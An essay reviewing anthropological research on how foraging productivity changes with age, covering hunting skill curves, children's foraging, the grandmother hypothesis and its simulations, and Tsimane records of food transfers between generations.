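Hunting skill peaks at 33 on average, but it changes slowly on either side of that age. An 18-year-old hunter already has 89 percent of the maximum skill, and he does not fall below that level again until after 56. At 80 he may still have two-thirds of the maximum. The peak age varies considerably by site. It is about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, 37 among the Ache, and 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

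The estimate for 80-year-olds is probably too high. Koster and colleagues write that their formula makes the loss of skill slow down near the end of life, when it should speed up. They add that their data do not cover the ages at which the faster loss would show. The sample also leaves out men too frail to hunt. The study is further limited because the Ache supplied 14,364 of the 23,747 records, nearly all the hunters were men, and few sites followed the same men over time.

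Skill is also not the same as meat. In the researchers' model, a harvest depends on skill, on hours spent hunting, and on things such as guns, dogs and companions:

harvest = *S*^*η* × *L*^*β* × *α*

*S* is skill, *L* is hours, and *α* stands for everything else. The exponents *η* and *β* determine how strongly the harvest responds to skill and to hours, and they differ between sites. A man of 80 with two-thirds of his peak skill brings home two-thirds as much meat in the same time as he did at his peak if *η* is 1, and 44 percent as much if *η* is 2. If he also hunts for half as long, and *β* is 1, the 44 percent falls to 22 percent. A man who produced 5,600 calories a day at his peak, about the average for an Ache man, would then produce about 1,240, which is less than he eats. A good dog or a younger companion might make up some of the difference.

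### Why some hunters decline faster than others

Within a site, hunters differ somewhat more in how fast they lose skill than in how fast they gain it. Small differences in the rate of loss add up. Suppose two men are equally good at 35, and afterward one loses 0.5 percent of his skill a year and the other 1.5 percent. At 65, the first still has 86 percent of his earlier skill and the second has 64 percent. Differences in learning speed matter less with age, because slow learners eventually catch up on most of what there is to learn.

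Koster and colleagues could not determine why the rates of loss differ, though they mention strength, stamina, knowledge and motivation as plausible reasons for differences in skill. Another likely reason is that most children grow on a fairly similar schedule, while injuries, failing eyesight and long illnesses affect some adults much more than others. Whatever the reason, age is a poor guide to what a particular old man can still do, so a camp that wanted to feed only useful elders would have to judge each one individually.

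Koster and colleagues also found that hunters with a high rate of gain tend to have a high rate of loss, especially among the Ache. They take this to mean that fast learners are still highly skilled later in life, but by their own definitions it should mean that fast learners also decline faster.

### An earlier plateau than the theory suggested

Earlier studies had put the peak in hunting returns later. In *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay*, Walker, Hill and colleagues (2002) found that Ache men's returns peaked between ages 37 and 42, well over a decade after their strength peaked at about 24. They also list peaks from other studies: the early 30s for the Hiwi, about 40 for the Machiguenga and Piro of Peru, 35 to 45 for the Gidra of Papua New Guinea, and 45 to 50 for the Hadza.

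Koster and colleagues describe their result as largely consistent with embodied capital theory, because at every site skill peaks after people are physically mature. But they do not find the distinct middle-age peak that the Ache studies had led people to expect. In their data, the average hunter already has 89 percent of his peak skill at 18, whereas Kaplan and colleagues report that an Ache man of 20 gets only a quarter as much meat per hour as a man in his prime. A hunter with 89 percent of peak skill would get so little only if the harvest rose with roughly the twelfth power of skill, which is not believable. Either the Ache are unusual, or something besides age lowered their young men's returns.

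Young Ache men raised on reservations had much less hunting practice than their elders, which would make the peak look later than it was when everyone hunted from boyhood. Walker and colleagues combined data from hunting trips in the early 1980s with data from trips between 1997 and 2000, and 11 young men who joined a hunting experiment in 2000 had previously spent only 2 percent of their days hunting. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this difference in practice and rightly argue that it still shows how much experience matters.

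The flatter curve also matters for the model of lifespan. Average skill grows by about 0.8 percent a year between 18 and 33, close to the 1 percent in the example above. It then shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year, so it is about the same at 56 as at 18. Harvests can rise faster than skill, so adult gains in harvests could still be substantial. But for an average hunter, the extra value of a longer life probably comes more from staying good at hunting than from getting better.

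### Children who feed themselves

Embodied capital theory also requires people to consume more than they produce early in life. ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020), a university article about Koster and colleagues' study, makes the strong claim that children produce "little to no food resources". The study is weak evidence for that claim because only 0.2 percent of its records came from children under 10.

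Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, compiled published data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. By age 5, the average child got about 20 percent as much food from foraging as a 20-year-old, and by age 10 about 50 percent. Some children collected much more when food was easy to reach. One 6-year-old Hadza child reportedly collected 7,000 calories of figs in a day, more than twice what an adult eats. Mikea children in Madagascar averaged 656 calories an hour digging a shallow wild tuber.

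The standard of comparison is a 20-year-old, though, who may not have reached peak ability. A Hiwi man of 20 gets about half as much game per hour as a man in his 30s, so a child who hunted half as well as the 20-year-old would be at a quarter of the adult peak. Returns from fruit rose quickly with age and then leveled off, while returns from game and tubers were still rising in the late teens. Pretelli and colleagues estimate an 89 percent probability that tubers demand more skill than fruit, and an 86 percent probability that game does. They are cautious about these comparisons because almost every study covered only one kind of food, so apparent differences between foods could be due to differences between peoples or methods.

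These results support the theory's claim that foods that are harder to obtain take longer to master. They also suggest that children need less support from adults than the theory assumes, at least where fruit or shallow roots are plentiful. If so, adults need a smaller surplus to raise children, and the rewards of learning are less necessary to explain long childhoods. *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* describes two rival explanations. Long childhood may be a by-product of long life, which could have evolved for another reason, such as the help that grandmothers give. Or it may be a stage in which children who cannot yet reproduce help their mothers have more children.

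### Growing or knowing

The hunting records and the data on children don't separate knowledge from size and strength. Rebecca Bliege Bird and Douglas Bird looked at whether children get less food because they have not learned enough or because they are small. They worked with the Meriam, who live on an island in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea. Pretelli and colleagues report that the Birds found children took no longer to master the more mentally demanding ways of getting seafood. Children matched adults sooner at fishing with lines and spears, which is hard to learn, than at collecting shellfish, which is easy to learn but favors longer legs and stronger arms. Among the Mardu of Western Australia, the Birds found that children who walked faster caught more goanna lizards.

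Experiments with the Hadza gave similar results. According to Walker and colleagues, researchers tested people at climbing baobab trees, digging tubers and shooting arrows. Performance either did not improve with age, or strength explained the improvement better than skill did. Children who spent years at boarding school, with little chance to practice, did not seem to perform worse later.

Supporters of embodied capital theory answered with a study of the Tsimane. For *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006) interviewed 59 men about 420 hunting trips that produced 654 kills. They also held archery contests, measured strength and asked people to identify animals from drawings of their tracks. None of the participants had been to school, so schooling could not explain why younger men did worse.

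They then looked at the parts of hunting separately. Noticing signs of animals, such as tracks, smells and calls, depended mainly on body size, as did hitting a stationary target. Finding and killing the animals took much longer to master, often another 10 to 20 years after a man reached adult size. This fits fairly well with later data from Koster and colleagues, who put the peak at ages 32, 36 and 32 in three Tsimane samples. The gap between these skills may also explain why the two sides got such different results. A strong teenager can already do well in an archery contest, even if he can't yet get close to a monkey without frightening it away.

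Gurven and colleagues also point out that children look more capable than they are if they collect shellfish only when shellfish are abundant, while adults go out in poor conditions too. This bias works in the opposite direction to the one created by the young Ache men's lack of practice.

The most direct test so far had mixed results. In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023) measured knowledge, height and grip strength among young people on an island where most families farm and fish. They tested knowledge with questions and pictures about local plants and animals, and then observed 370 foraging trips. Ten-year-olds got 80 percent of the maximum return from collecting shellfish but only about 30 percent from trapping birds and small mammals, as embodied capital theory predicts. However, people who knew more did not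 bring back more food, and if anything brought back slightly less. Taller people collected more shellfish.

Knowledge may still be useful to foragers. Only 31 of 724 traps caught anything, so the trapping data could hide a sizable effect. The test also covered subjects unrelated to trapping or shellfish, such as medicinal plants. Most importantly, people on Pemba nearly always forage in groups. The amount of shellfish they can reach depends heavily on the tide, so if one person knows when the water will be lowest, everyone who goes along benefits, and comparing that person's harvest with the others' would show no advantage. An old person who knew the tides could help the group in the same way without collecting any shellfish.

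Size and strength seem to explain much of children's improvement, especially at simple tasks, but they cannot easily explain why hunters keep improving after they stop growing. Experience is the most likely reason, though a man with children to feed may also try harder. Some of what made older people productive therefore does not depend on strength, and how much of it they can still use depends on which tasks they do.

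### Changing tasks as strength fades

If tasks differ in how much strength and skill they need, people should move between them over their lives. Hadza boys, for example, turn from fruit and shallow roots to honey and hunting in their mid to late teens. On Pemba, Pretelli and colleagues know of only one grown man who sometimes sets traps. They suggest that adults leave trapping and much of the shellfish collecting to the young because adults' time is worth more on other tasks, even though an average forager can collect over three kilograms of unprocessed shellfish in three hours.

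The same reasoning applies as strength fades. Suppose a man at full strength brings in 1,000 calories an hour by hunting, and this return falls in proportion to his strength. Making arrows takes little strength, and an hour of it lets other men bring in an extra 600 calories. At 35 the man contributes more by hunting, but once his strength falls below 60 percent of its peak, he contributes more by making arrows. At half strength he would bring in 500 calories an hour by hunting, so switching to arrows adds 100 calories an hour.

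Older people seem to shift toward work that needs less strength, though researchers have measured this shift less carefully than hunting. Savanna Pumé women, for example, spend more of their time processing food after 40. Old men might also keep doing part of a hunt. Ache men often hunt together, and one man may find an animal that another kills. A man too slow for the chase could still find a fresh trail and call the others. If the records credit the meat only to the man who made the kill, they leave out the tracker's contribution.

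Hadza women do not fit this pattern neatly, because they shift from fruit to roots as they age, and digging roots is harder work. Decades of added skill do not explain the shift either, since women already dig at full speed in early adulthood. Younger women may prefer berries because picking them is easier to combine with looking after a baby. If so, women's tasks change after their childbearing years as much because they no longer have babies of their own to look after as because they lose strength.

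Changing tasks also makes older people more dependent on others. The man who makes arrows contributes 600 calories an hour only if hunters need his arrows. If the camp has few able hunters, or they already have enough arrows, another hour of his work brings in no more meat, and he can add only what he can still catch himself.

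## Whether grandmothers' food explains long life after menopause

Women stop having children by their mid-40s, and a forager woman of 45 can expect to live about 20 more years. A gene that kept her healthy at 60 would not help her bear another child, so natural selection should favor it only if she uses those years to help her relatives. According to the grandmother hypothesis, long life after menopause evolved partly because older women gave their families more food than they took, which let their daughters have more surviving children.

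### From tubers to longer lives

Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones set out the theory in *Hadza Women's Time Allocation, Offspring Provisioning, and the Evolution of Long Postmenopausal Life Spans* (1997), after noticing how hard older Hadza women worked. Later versions begin nearly two million years ago, when Africa became drier and its forests shrank. Young apes can pick soft forest fruit for themselves once they stop nursing. In more open country, much of the available food was in starchy underground tubers. An adult with a digging stick could live well on deep tubers, but a child of three could not dig them up, so someone had to feed it.

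A mother can feed her weaned child until her next baby arrives. Making milk then uses about 600 calories a day, and caring for the baby interrupts her digging. An older woman with no baby of her own can feed the weaned child instead, which lets the mother wean earlier and become pregnant again sooner. Women who age slowly can help for longer, so they leave more descendants, who inherit the slower aging. After enough generations, many women live well past menopause.

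Suppose a woman bears children between the ages of 20 and 40. She has five children if she gives birth every five years and seven if she gives birth every three. Her mother is related to each grandchild by one quarter and to each of her own children by one half. If all the children are equally likely to survive, the two extra grandchildren add as much to the grandmother's inclusive fitness as one more child of her own would.

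The grandmother hypothesis tries to explain why women live so long, not why they stop having children. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones point out in *Human Life Histories*, a later book chapter, that chimpanzees have their last births at about the same age as women. They conclude that humans and chimpanzees inherited the timing of menopause from a shared ancestor, and that humans' long life evolved later. In 1957, the biologist George Williams had taken long life for granted and asked why fertility ends so early. He suggested that late births had become dangerous, so women who stopped early and looked after their existing children left more descendants. Evidence against his idea is therefore not always evidence against the grandmother hypothesis.

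### A year with the Hadza

Hawkes and O'Connell lived with a changing group of 35 to 75 Hadza from September 1985 to July 1986, apart from a break early in 1986. On each day of observation, one of them walked through camp about 13 times and noted what everyone was doing. They used these notes to work out how 90 people spent their time. They divided the year into seven seasons according to where people camped and what they ate. In the late dry season, for example, women dug tubers and men ambushed animals at night from blinds near water. When the rains came, people moved closer to berries and honey.

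| Group | Hours a week getting food | Hours a week processing food in camp |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 6 to 13 | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| Teenage girls | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Women of childbearing age | 27.6 | 8.2 |
| Women past menopause | 36.8 | 6.9 |
| Teenage boys | 44.4 | 4.1 |
| Men | 28.9 | 4.2 |

Women past menopause spent about nine more hours a week getting food than younger women did, mostly digging tubers. At the average return of 729 calories an hour that Davison and Gurven give for hunter-gatherers, the extra time would bring in about 960 calories a day, close to what a small child eats. But Hawkes and colleagues did not measure returns by age. They assumed that women who went out together to the same patch collected food at similar rates, and so used hours as a measure of food collected. *Human Life Histories* cites the same researchers' 1989 work for the claim that older women dig tubers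 as fast as younger adults.

The researchers then compared how long women foraged in each season with how much weight children gained. If a mother had no nursing baby, her children gained more weight when she foraged longer, and her foraging time accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their weight changes. If she was nursing, it accounted for only 13 percent. Mothers foraged least when their babies were youngest, which was when their older helpers foraged most. After allowing for the mother's and child's own foraging time, the helper's time accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in weight among nursing mothers' weaned children, and 47 percent among the youngest of those children.

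This is what the theory predicts, but the sample was tiny, with nine women past menopause and eight nursing mothers. The published table gives sample sizes of six or seven weight changes for the children of mothers without a baby, and 25 or 26 for the children of nursing mothers. The significance levels make sense only if these numbers are degrees of freedom, in which case the samples were about 10 and 29. Some people also appeared in several seasons, and the analysis treated each appearance as independent. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, a later statement of the theory, calls this evidence a "small initial sample".

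A more serious difficulty is that the correlation between helpers' foraging and children's weight depends on two unusual seasons. Children lost an average of 1 kilogram across eight measured changes in the late dry season, and gained an average of 2 kilograms across eight at the start of the rains. In the other seasons with data, the average gain was 0.2 kilograms or less. Once the researchers removed the effect of the two unusual seasons, the correlation fell to zero, although the one for mothers without babies remained. Hawkes and colleagues argue that the seasons may have affected children's weight precisely because women foraged more in some than in others. That is possible, but anything else that improved when the rains came, such as the supply of sweet berries, could produce the same correlation. The researchers also used a simple bathroom scale until January, so the two largest seasonal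 changes were measured with the less accurate scale.

Of the eight helpers called "grandmothers," two were the mother's own mother, two were the father's mother, two were the mother's aunts, one was the mother's grandmother, and one was a more distant relative. In comments printed with the study, Michael Gurven and Kim Hill asked whether children also gained weight when older women unrelated to them worked harder. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a woman was feeding particular children or whether the whole camp ate better when everyone worked more. Gurven and Hill also pointed out that nobody had shown that the extra food led to shorter gaps between births, which the theory requires.

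### Childhood and lifespan in apes and humans

A child's weight over a few months reveals little about how lifespans evolved, so Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1998), in *Grandmothering, menopause, and the evolution of human life histories*, combined the theory with the biologist Eric Charnov's general model of how mammals divide their lives. In Charnov's model, as in Kaplan and colleagues', a lower adult death rate makes it worthwhile to keep growing longer before breeding. The model therefore predicts that the time from weaning to maturity is a roughly constant fraction of average adult lifespan among related species.

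| Species | Average adult lifespan (years) | Weaning to maturity (years) | Maturation time as a fraction of adult lifespan | Daughters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 17.9 | 8.3 | 0.46 | 0.063 |
| Gorillas | 13.9 | 6.3 | 0.45 | 0.126 |
| Chimpanzees | 17.9 | 8.2 | 0.46 | 0.087 |
| Humans | 32.9 | 14.5 | 0.44 | 0.142 |

Humans fit the pattern only if their adult lifespan includes the years after menopause. Hawkes and colleagues take this to suggest that women keep producing descendants in those years through their daughters and other younger relatives.

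Women have babies more often than Charnov's model predicts. In the model, animals that mature later have larger babies less often, so the time to maturity multiplied by the yearly number of daughters should be roughly constant. For chimpanzees the product is about 0.7. At that value, a species that took 14.5 years to mature would have 0.048 daughters a year, or one baby of either sex about every ten years. Women in the human data have one about every three and a half years. Hawkes and colleagues attribute the difference to grandmothers, whose work adds to what the mother can do alone.

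The high birth rate is good evidence that human mothers get help, but that help could come from fathers, older children or the whole camp, not only from grandmothers. Kaplan and colleagues' model of embodied capital also predicts that long childhoods go with long lives, without any help from grandmothers. The 1998 model compares living species, so it cannot show that a population of apes would evolve human lifespans if some older females began to feed children.

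### Simulating the change

In 2011, *Grandmothering and natural selection* concluded from a simulation that the benefits of grandmothering are too small to affect how long people live. Hawkes doubted this result and worked on another simulation with Kim and Coxworth. Their 2012 paper, *Increased longevity evolves from grandmothering*, found that grandmothers' help alone could double adult lifespans in less than 60,000 years.

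*Grandmas Made Humans Live Longer* (2012), a University of Utah press release, describes a simulation in which apes initially live another 25 years on average after reaching adulthood, and only 1 percent of females live long enough to become grandmothers. Each newborn has a 5 percent chance of a mutation that lengthens or shortens its life. After 24,000 to 60,000 years, adults live another 49 years, and 43 percent of adult women are grandmothers. The speed of this change depends on how much less vigorously young males compete for mates when they put more energy into maintaining their bodies for a longer life.

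Kim and colleagues restricted the help that grandmothers could give in their model. A grandmother must be between 45 and 75, can support only one child at a time, cannot take a child under 2, and does not favor her daughter's children over anyone else's.

Kim, McQueen and colleagues (2014), in *Grandmothering drives the evolution of longevity in a probabilistic model*, assume that a child depends on an adult until its age reaches one sixth of its expected adult lifespan, and that a woman becomes too frail to help at twice that lifespan or at 75, whichever comes first. If the expected adult lifespan is 24 years, children become independent at 4 and women become frail at 48. Fertility ends at 45, so a woman has at most three years to act as a grandmother. If the expected adult lifespan is 42 years, children become independent at 7 and women can help until 75.

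Without grandmothers' help, longer lives bring longer childhoods, so mothers have to wait longer between births, and populations die out once adult lifespan reaches 29 years. When grandmothers help, a mother can hand over her child at age 2 and conceive again, and populations can grow at adult lifespans of up to 60 years.

Long life seems to spread differently in this model than in the theory. A woman who lives longer gives her own relatives almost no advantage, because her help can go to any child in a population of about a thousand. Longer life comes with slower-growing children, and it probably spreads mainly because grandmothers free mothers from having to look after these children until they are independent. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a population with grandmothers can support long lives than that selection favors women who help their own daughters.

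The 2014 version, which lets births, deaths and mutations happen by chance, also made the result less certain. The shift to human lifespans takes 5 to 10 times as long as in the first simulation and may not happen at all. Both apelike and humanlike lifespans can be stable, so a population with grandmothers may keep apelike lifespans indefinitely. A supplement to a related model by Coxworth and colleagues shows that the timing also depends on the mutation rate the modelers choose. The 60,000 years should not be taken as an estimate of how long the change took in our ancestors.

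The first simulation starts from the generous assumption that adults have 25 years left to live, while the University of Utah gives 15 or 16 years for real chimpanzees. In the 2014 model, help from grandmothers matters only when adult lifespan passes 22.5 years, because below that women become frail before they stop having children. So something other than grandmothering might have had to lengthen apes' lives first.

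In the model, a grandmother who adopts a child takes over its care completely, and the mother can become pregnant again at once. In real life, many older Ache and Hiwi women probably bring in less food than they eat, so they could hardly feed a child for years without help.

The 2012 simulation also fixed the end of women's fertility at 45. *Evolution of longevity, age at last birth and sexual conflict with grandmothering* (2019) notes that this left open why women do not go on having children as their lives lengthen. The 2019 paper and *Why does women's fertility end in mid-life?* describe later models in which the age at last birth evolves along with lifespan.

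*Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause* describes a different kind of simulation, in which women lived 21.9 time units after their last birth if they could both help grandchildren and invest in mental abilities whose benefits come later in life. Without grandmothering the figure fell to 1.6, and without the delayed benefit of mental abilities it fell to 2.1. Neither grandmothering nor mental abilities were enough alone in this model, so the grandmother hypothesis and embodied capital theory may each describe part of the cause.

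### Records of births and deaths

If grandmothers' help had large effects, children with a living grandmother should survive more often or have younger siblings sooner. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado looked for such effects among the Ache, using family histories from 1890 to 1970, when the Ache lived entirely by foraging. Children with a living grandmother survived a little more often, and adults with a living mother had slightly more children, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hill and Hurtado calculated that benefits this small could not explain why women stop having children when they do.

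Hawkes and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping the grandmother hypothesis. First, Hill and Hurtado had tested Williams's idea that women gain by stopping early, whereas the grandmother hypothesis takes the end of fertility as given. Second, a woman whose mother has died may get help from an aunt, as some Hadza women did, so comparing women with and without living mothers understates the value of older women's help. Third, Ache men provided more than 85 percent of the calories, so food from older women mattered less than it did among the Hadza. The third reason may well be correct, but it makes the hypothesis depend on what our ancestors ate. If their men hunted as successfully as Ache men do, grandmothers' food would have done little to lengthen lives.

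Studies of other populations give mixed results. Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace's 2008 review of child mortality, *Who Keeps Children Alive?*, found that mothers' mothers tended to improve children's survival and that the effects of fathers' mothers varied more. A father's presence improved survival in only about a third of the studies. The review is also relevant to how the simulations treat young children. Kim and colleagues cite its finding that losing a mother is catastrophic for a very young child, but that in five studies the effect disappeared once the child was 2.

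Some of the best-known evidence in favor comes from farming communities. In 2004, Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues used parish records from Finland and Canada to show that women had about two more grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. This correlation is sizable, but it may not be causal, because a family with good land or good health may have both long-lived grandmothers and more surviving children. Falling death and birth rates can also hide a real benefit, because women born later live longer and have fewer grandchildren.

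*Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) describes later Finnish findings that link the help grandmothers gave to the support they needed themselves. Young children survived better if they had a grandmother aged 50 to 75, but the benefit disappeared once she was over 75 and in poor health. Infants did best if their grandmother was alive but lived in another household. One explanation is that a grandmother in the same house ate food that would otherwise have gone to the children.

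In some societies, grandmothers seem to do harm. Page and colleagues cite research that linked the presence of a mother's mother to higher child mortality in matrilineal societies, where people trace descent through women, because of competition for resources. Competition between the generations can instead burden the older woman. In rural Gambia, when a mother and her daughter were having children at the same time, the mother waited longer between births and became less likely to have another child. Fathers' mothers seldom appear to help, and their presence is associated with worse outcomes for children more often than the presence of mothers' mothers is. Many other studies find no effect.

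### How often a grandmother can help

A grandmother can help only if she is alive, lives nearby and is reasonably healthy. Page and colleagues looked at how often this is true among the Agta of the Philippines, who fish, hunt and gather, and also do some farming and paid work. They followed 78 children under 6 in ten camps for about nine hours each, recording every 20 seconds who was looking after the child.

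| | Mother's mother | Father's mother |
|---|---|---|
| Children with this grandmother alive | 55% | 44% |
| Children living in the same camp as her | 32% | 14% |
| Children who received any direct care from her | 28% | 10% |

The mother's mother provided 3 percent of the care given to children under 2 and 1.9 percent of the care given to older children. The father's mother provided 0.3 percent for both age groups. When a grandmother did help, she often did demanding work such as feeding or washing the child. This help could still matter if she gave it when the child needed it most.

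Agta women have their last child at about 41 and are about 52 when that child stops needing much care. Page and colleagues put the start of frailty at 59, which leaves a grandmother only seven years when she is both fit and free of young children. They based that age on an estimate that an Agta woman of 45 lives another 14 years on average. Among the peoples in Gurven and Kaplan's data, the average is about 21 years. If frailty began at 66 instead, a grandmother would have 14 such years.

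Women with young children of their own still helped with their grandchildren. Grandmothers under 52 gave about as much care in total as those aged 52 to 59, but they had fewer grandchildren, so each one got more. The six grandmothers over 59 gave almost none. For each additional grandchild under 2, a grandmother gave any one grandchild about a third less care, although the exact size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 29 grandmothers.

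The Agta study measured childcare rather than food, so it is an indirect test of a theory about food. A woman who spent all day digging tubers for her grandchildren would be recorded as giving them little care. But grandmothers usually have to live near their grandchildren to feed them, and Page and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of Ache and Hiwi women in their 30s lived with their mothers. BaYaka grandmothers in the Congo, however, give about four times as much direct care as Agta grandmothers, perhaps because BaYaka women have fewer children and finish having them earlier.

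Rare help can still favor longer lives if it has a large effect. If a grandmother is available to one child in ten and raises that child's chance of surviving by 20 percentage points, average survival rises by 2 points. A difference that small would be hard to detect in the records of births and deaths, but over thousands of generations it could be enough for selection to act on.

### Why a late last birth is hard to feed

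The tests so far concern long life, while Hagen looked at what would happen if women kept having children for longer. He simulated the food that a couple and their children produce and eat from the time the mother is 20 until she would be 80, allowing for deaths. Children leave at 20 to start their own families. He ran the model 7,776 times with different assumptions about how fast people learn, how much strength matters, how much adults produce and when women give birth. The table gives the average daily balance between what the family produces and what it eats.

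| Age at last birth | Children per woman, births every 3 years | Calories a day, births every 3 years | Calories a day, births every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | +225 | +327 |
| 38 | 6.1 | −40 | +148 |
| 50 | 8.8 | −332 | −78 |
| 60 | 10.3 | −503 | −248 |

A family can survive years of food shortage if other families have enough to spare. But if every family produces much less food than it eats over a lifetime, sharing cannot feed everyone. With births every three years and the last at 38, which is typical of foragers, families produce almost as much food as they eat, with a daily deficit of 40 calories. If the last birth is at 50, the deficit grows to 332 calories a day.

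Timing explains much of the change. Young couples with several small children usually need food from others. If a mother has her last child at 38, the family starts to produce a surplus when she is about 45 and can then feed younger families, such as those of her grown children. If she keeps having children until 50, the surplus starts when she is about 57, and by then there is a good chance that she or her husband has died.

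Older people's surplus can feed young families only because older children provide much of their own food. If women give birth every three years and have their last child at 38, the children in an average family eat 2,077 calories a day but also produce 1,399. If they produced nothing, the daily deficit would be about 1,440 calories instead of 40. In a separate model of a whole population, Hagen found that adults could replace children's production only if they produced as much as the most productive forager peoples do.

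The simulation supports the idea that older adults' food matters, but it cannot show whether that food comes mainly from grandmothers. It adds up what everyone produces and eats without tracking who feeds whom, so a thousand calories from a grandmother count the same as a thousand from her husband or from an unrelated hunter. Hagen says the results fit several theories equally well.

Hagen's model also cannot show the order in which the traits evolved. Hagen kept lifespans, growth and the gap between births close to those of foragers today, and changed only the age at last birth. The results show that very late births would fit badly with the other traits of human life today. But a population whose women gave birth at 55 might also have had longer gaps between births or faster-growing children. Hungry couples in the model also do not delay their next baby or work harder, though real couples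 probably would.

### The dispute over men's food

Men have a larger role in embodied capital theory, which holds that couples raise their children together, men specialize in hunting, and both grandparents later pass on food. Men produced most of the surplus among the Ache and Hiwi. In his comment on the 1997 study, Raymond Hames cites evidence that Ache children were more likely to die if they lost their father, although the effect was not significant among the Hiwi. Gurven and Hill add that men's fertility also falls with age, about five years later than women's, so men's long lives need explaining too. They also argue that people have eaten a lot of meat for several hundred thousand years.

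Hawkes and colleagues answer that hunting with bows is too unreliable to feed children day by day. In the late dry season of 1985, the Hadza they lived with acquired 27 large carcasses in 47 days, yet the children the researchers weighed lost weight. When the rains came, hunters killed only one impala in 18 days, and the children gained weight. But the children might have lost even more weight in the dry season without the meat. Hames also objected that the study had not measured what fathers contributed, so it could not show that grandmothers were the better helpers.

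*Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 2025) renews the case against men as providers. It argues that Hadza data contradict key parts of the idea that nuclear families arose because ancestral men favored their own mates and children when they shared meat. It also argues that men stayed with women mainly to keep rivals away. Longer lives would have increased this rivalry, because men stay fertile to older ages than women. At the death rates Hagen uses, there are about 1.44 men of fertile age for every fertile woman. He notes, however, that men tend to be more committed to one partner where they outnumber women, which could also make them better providers.

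Children can eat a hunter's meat even if he does not favor his own family. When a hunter kills a giraffe and the whole camp shares it, his grandchildren get some, but so do everyone else's. Wide sharing therefore weakens selection for longer life in hunters without making their food less useful to the camp. The same would be true of older women's tubers if the women shared them as widely. Gurven and Hill asked in 1997 whom the older Hadza women fed, but the study's figures on foraging hours and children's weight cannot show this.

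Hawkes and colleagues have an explanation for men's long lives that does not depend on meat. Genes that slow aging in women would probably slow it in their sons too, so selection on grandmothers could have lengthened the lives of both sexes. If so, the food a man of 65 provides may be valuable to his family even though such food played no part in the evolution of men's long lives.

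## Who gives food to whom across generations

To find out whom older people feed, researchers need records of who produced food and who ate it. The most detailed records of this kind come from the Tsimane, forager-horticulturalists of lowland Bolivia. Hooper, Gurven and colleagues followed 1,254 people in eight Tsimane communities for an average of 14 months in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (2015).

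### Tracing food to the people who ate it

Tsimane assistants lived in the villages and interviewed each family about twice a week. They asked what each member had hunted, caught or harvested in the past two days, who had eaten it in cooked meals, and who had received some of it raw. This gave Hooper and colleagues about 93 days of records per person. They divided the credit for game and fish equally among the people who had caught them together, and the credit for crops among those who had worked in the field or harvested the crops.

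The researchers counted gifts of raw food by weight. They then divided the remaining food among the people at the meal in proportion to their estimated needs, based on age, sex and weight. Suppose a man brings home 6,000 calories of fish, gives 1,500 raw to his married daughter, and eats the rest with his wife and a grandson. If the three need food in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2, he gets 2,000 calories, his wife 1,500 and the boy 1,000. If he also eats 900 calories of manioc that his wife grew, his net transfer to her is 1,500 minus 900, or 600 calories.

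Raw fish given to a daughter counts as a gift to her even if she feeds most of it to her children, so the records probably understate how much of the grandparents' food reaches grandchildren. The records are also based on the assumption that everyone at a meal eats what they need, so they would not show if an old woman regularly took less to leave more for the children.

### Parents and grandparents

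On average, Tsimane adults produced more food than they ate from their late 20s through their 60s. Averaged across all ages, fathers gave their children a net 1,107 calories a day and mothers gave 559. (The article's text prints 177 for mothers, but that is the number of mothers in the sample.) Both gave most in their 30s, when fathers gave 1,737 calories a day and mothers gave 1,042. These figures leave out breast milk, which would add about 600 calories a day for mothers who were nursing. That is more than the 517 calories a day that mothers in their 20s gave on average.

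Grandfathers gave a net 223 calories a day to all their grandchildren combined, peaking at 337 in their 60s. Grandmothers gave 117, peaking at 176 in their 40s. A child of about 10 received roughly 160 calories a day directly from grandparents and 750 from parents. Children under 12 received 90 calories a day more from their grandparents if their mother had died or lived elsewhere, and 60 more if their father had.

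Some grandparents took over a child's care completely. *From the womb to the tomb* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2012) reports that 17 people in a related Tsimane survey had lived apart from living parents as children, nearly always after a divorce. All but one had lived with grandparents.

Grandparents may also work harder when they have more grandchildren to feed. In *The structure of energy production and redistribution among Tsimane' forager-horticulturalists*, Hooper (2011) found that grandparents of both sexes produced more when more grandchildren were present. This could partly be because young families choose to live near productive grandparents.

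These figures give only limited support to the grandmother hypothesis. Tsimane grandmothers fed their grandchildren, but grandfathers gave about twice as much and continued for longer. Grandmothers in their 60s gave 86 calories a day and those over 70 gave 12, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

### What men and women give after 60

The contrast between older men and women is even larger when food given to spouses, children and children-in-law is counted. The table shows average net transfers in calories a day. A minus sign means the older person received more than they gave. The last column is the sum of the other four, so it describes someone with all four kinds of relative in the village.

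| Age and sex | To children | To grandchildren | To spouse | To children-in-law | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 40–49 | 726 | 176 | −94 | −41 | 767 |
| Women 50–59 | 619 | 147 | −157 | −179 | 430 |
| Women 60–69 | −392 | 86 | −724 | −481 | −1,511 |
| Women 70 and over | −556 | 12 | −492 | −609 | −1,645 |
| Men 40–49 | 1,249 | 205 | 267 | 105 | 1,826 |
| Men 50–59 | 1,313 | 183 | 165 | −117 | 1,544 |
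| Men 60–69 | 823 | 337 | 230 | 71 | 1,461 |
| Men 70 and over | 108 | 204 | 363 | 135 | 810 |

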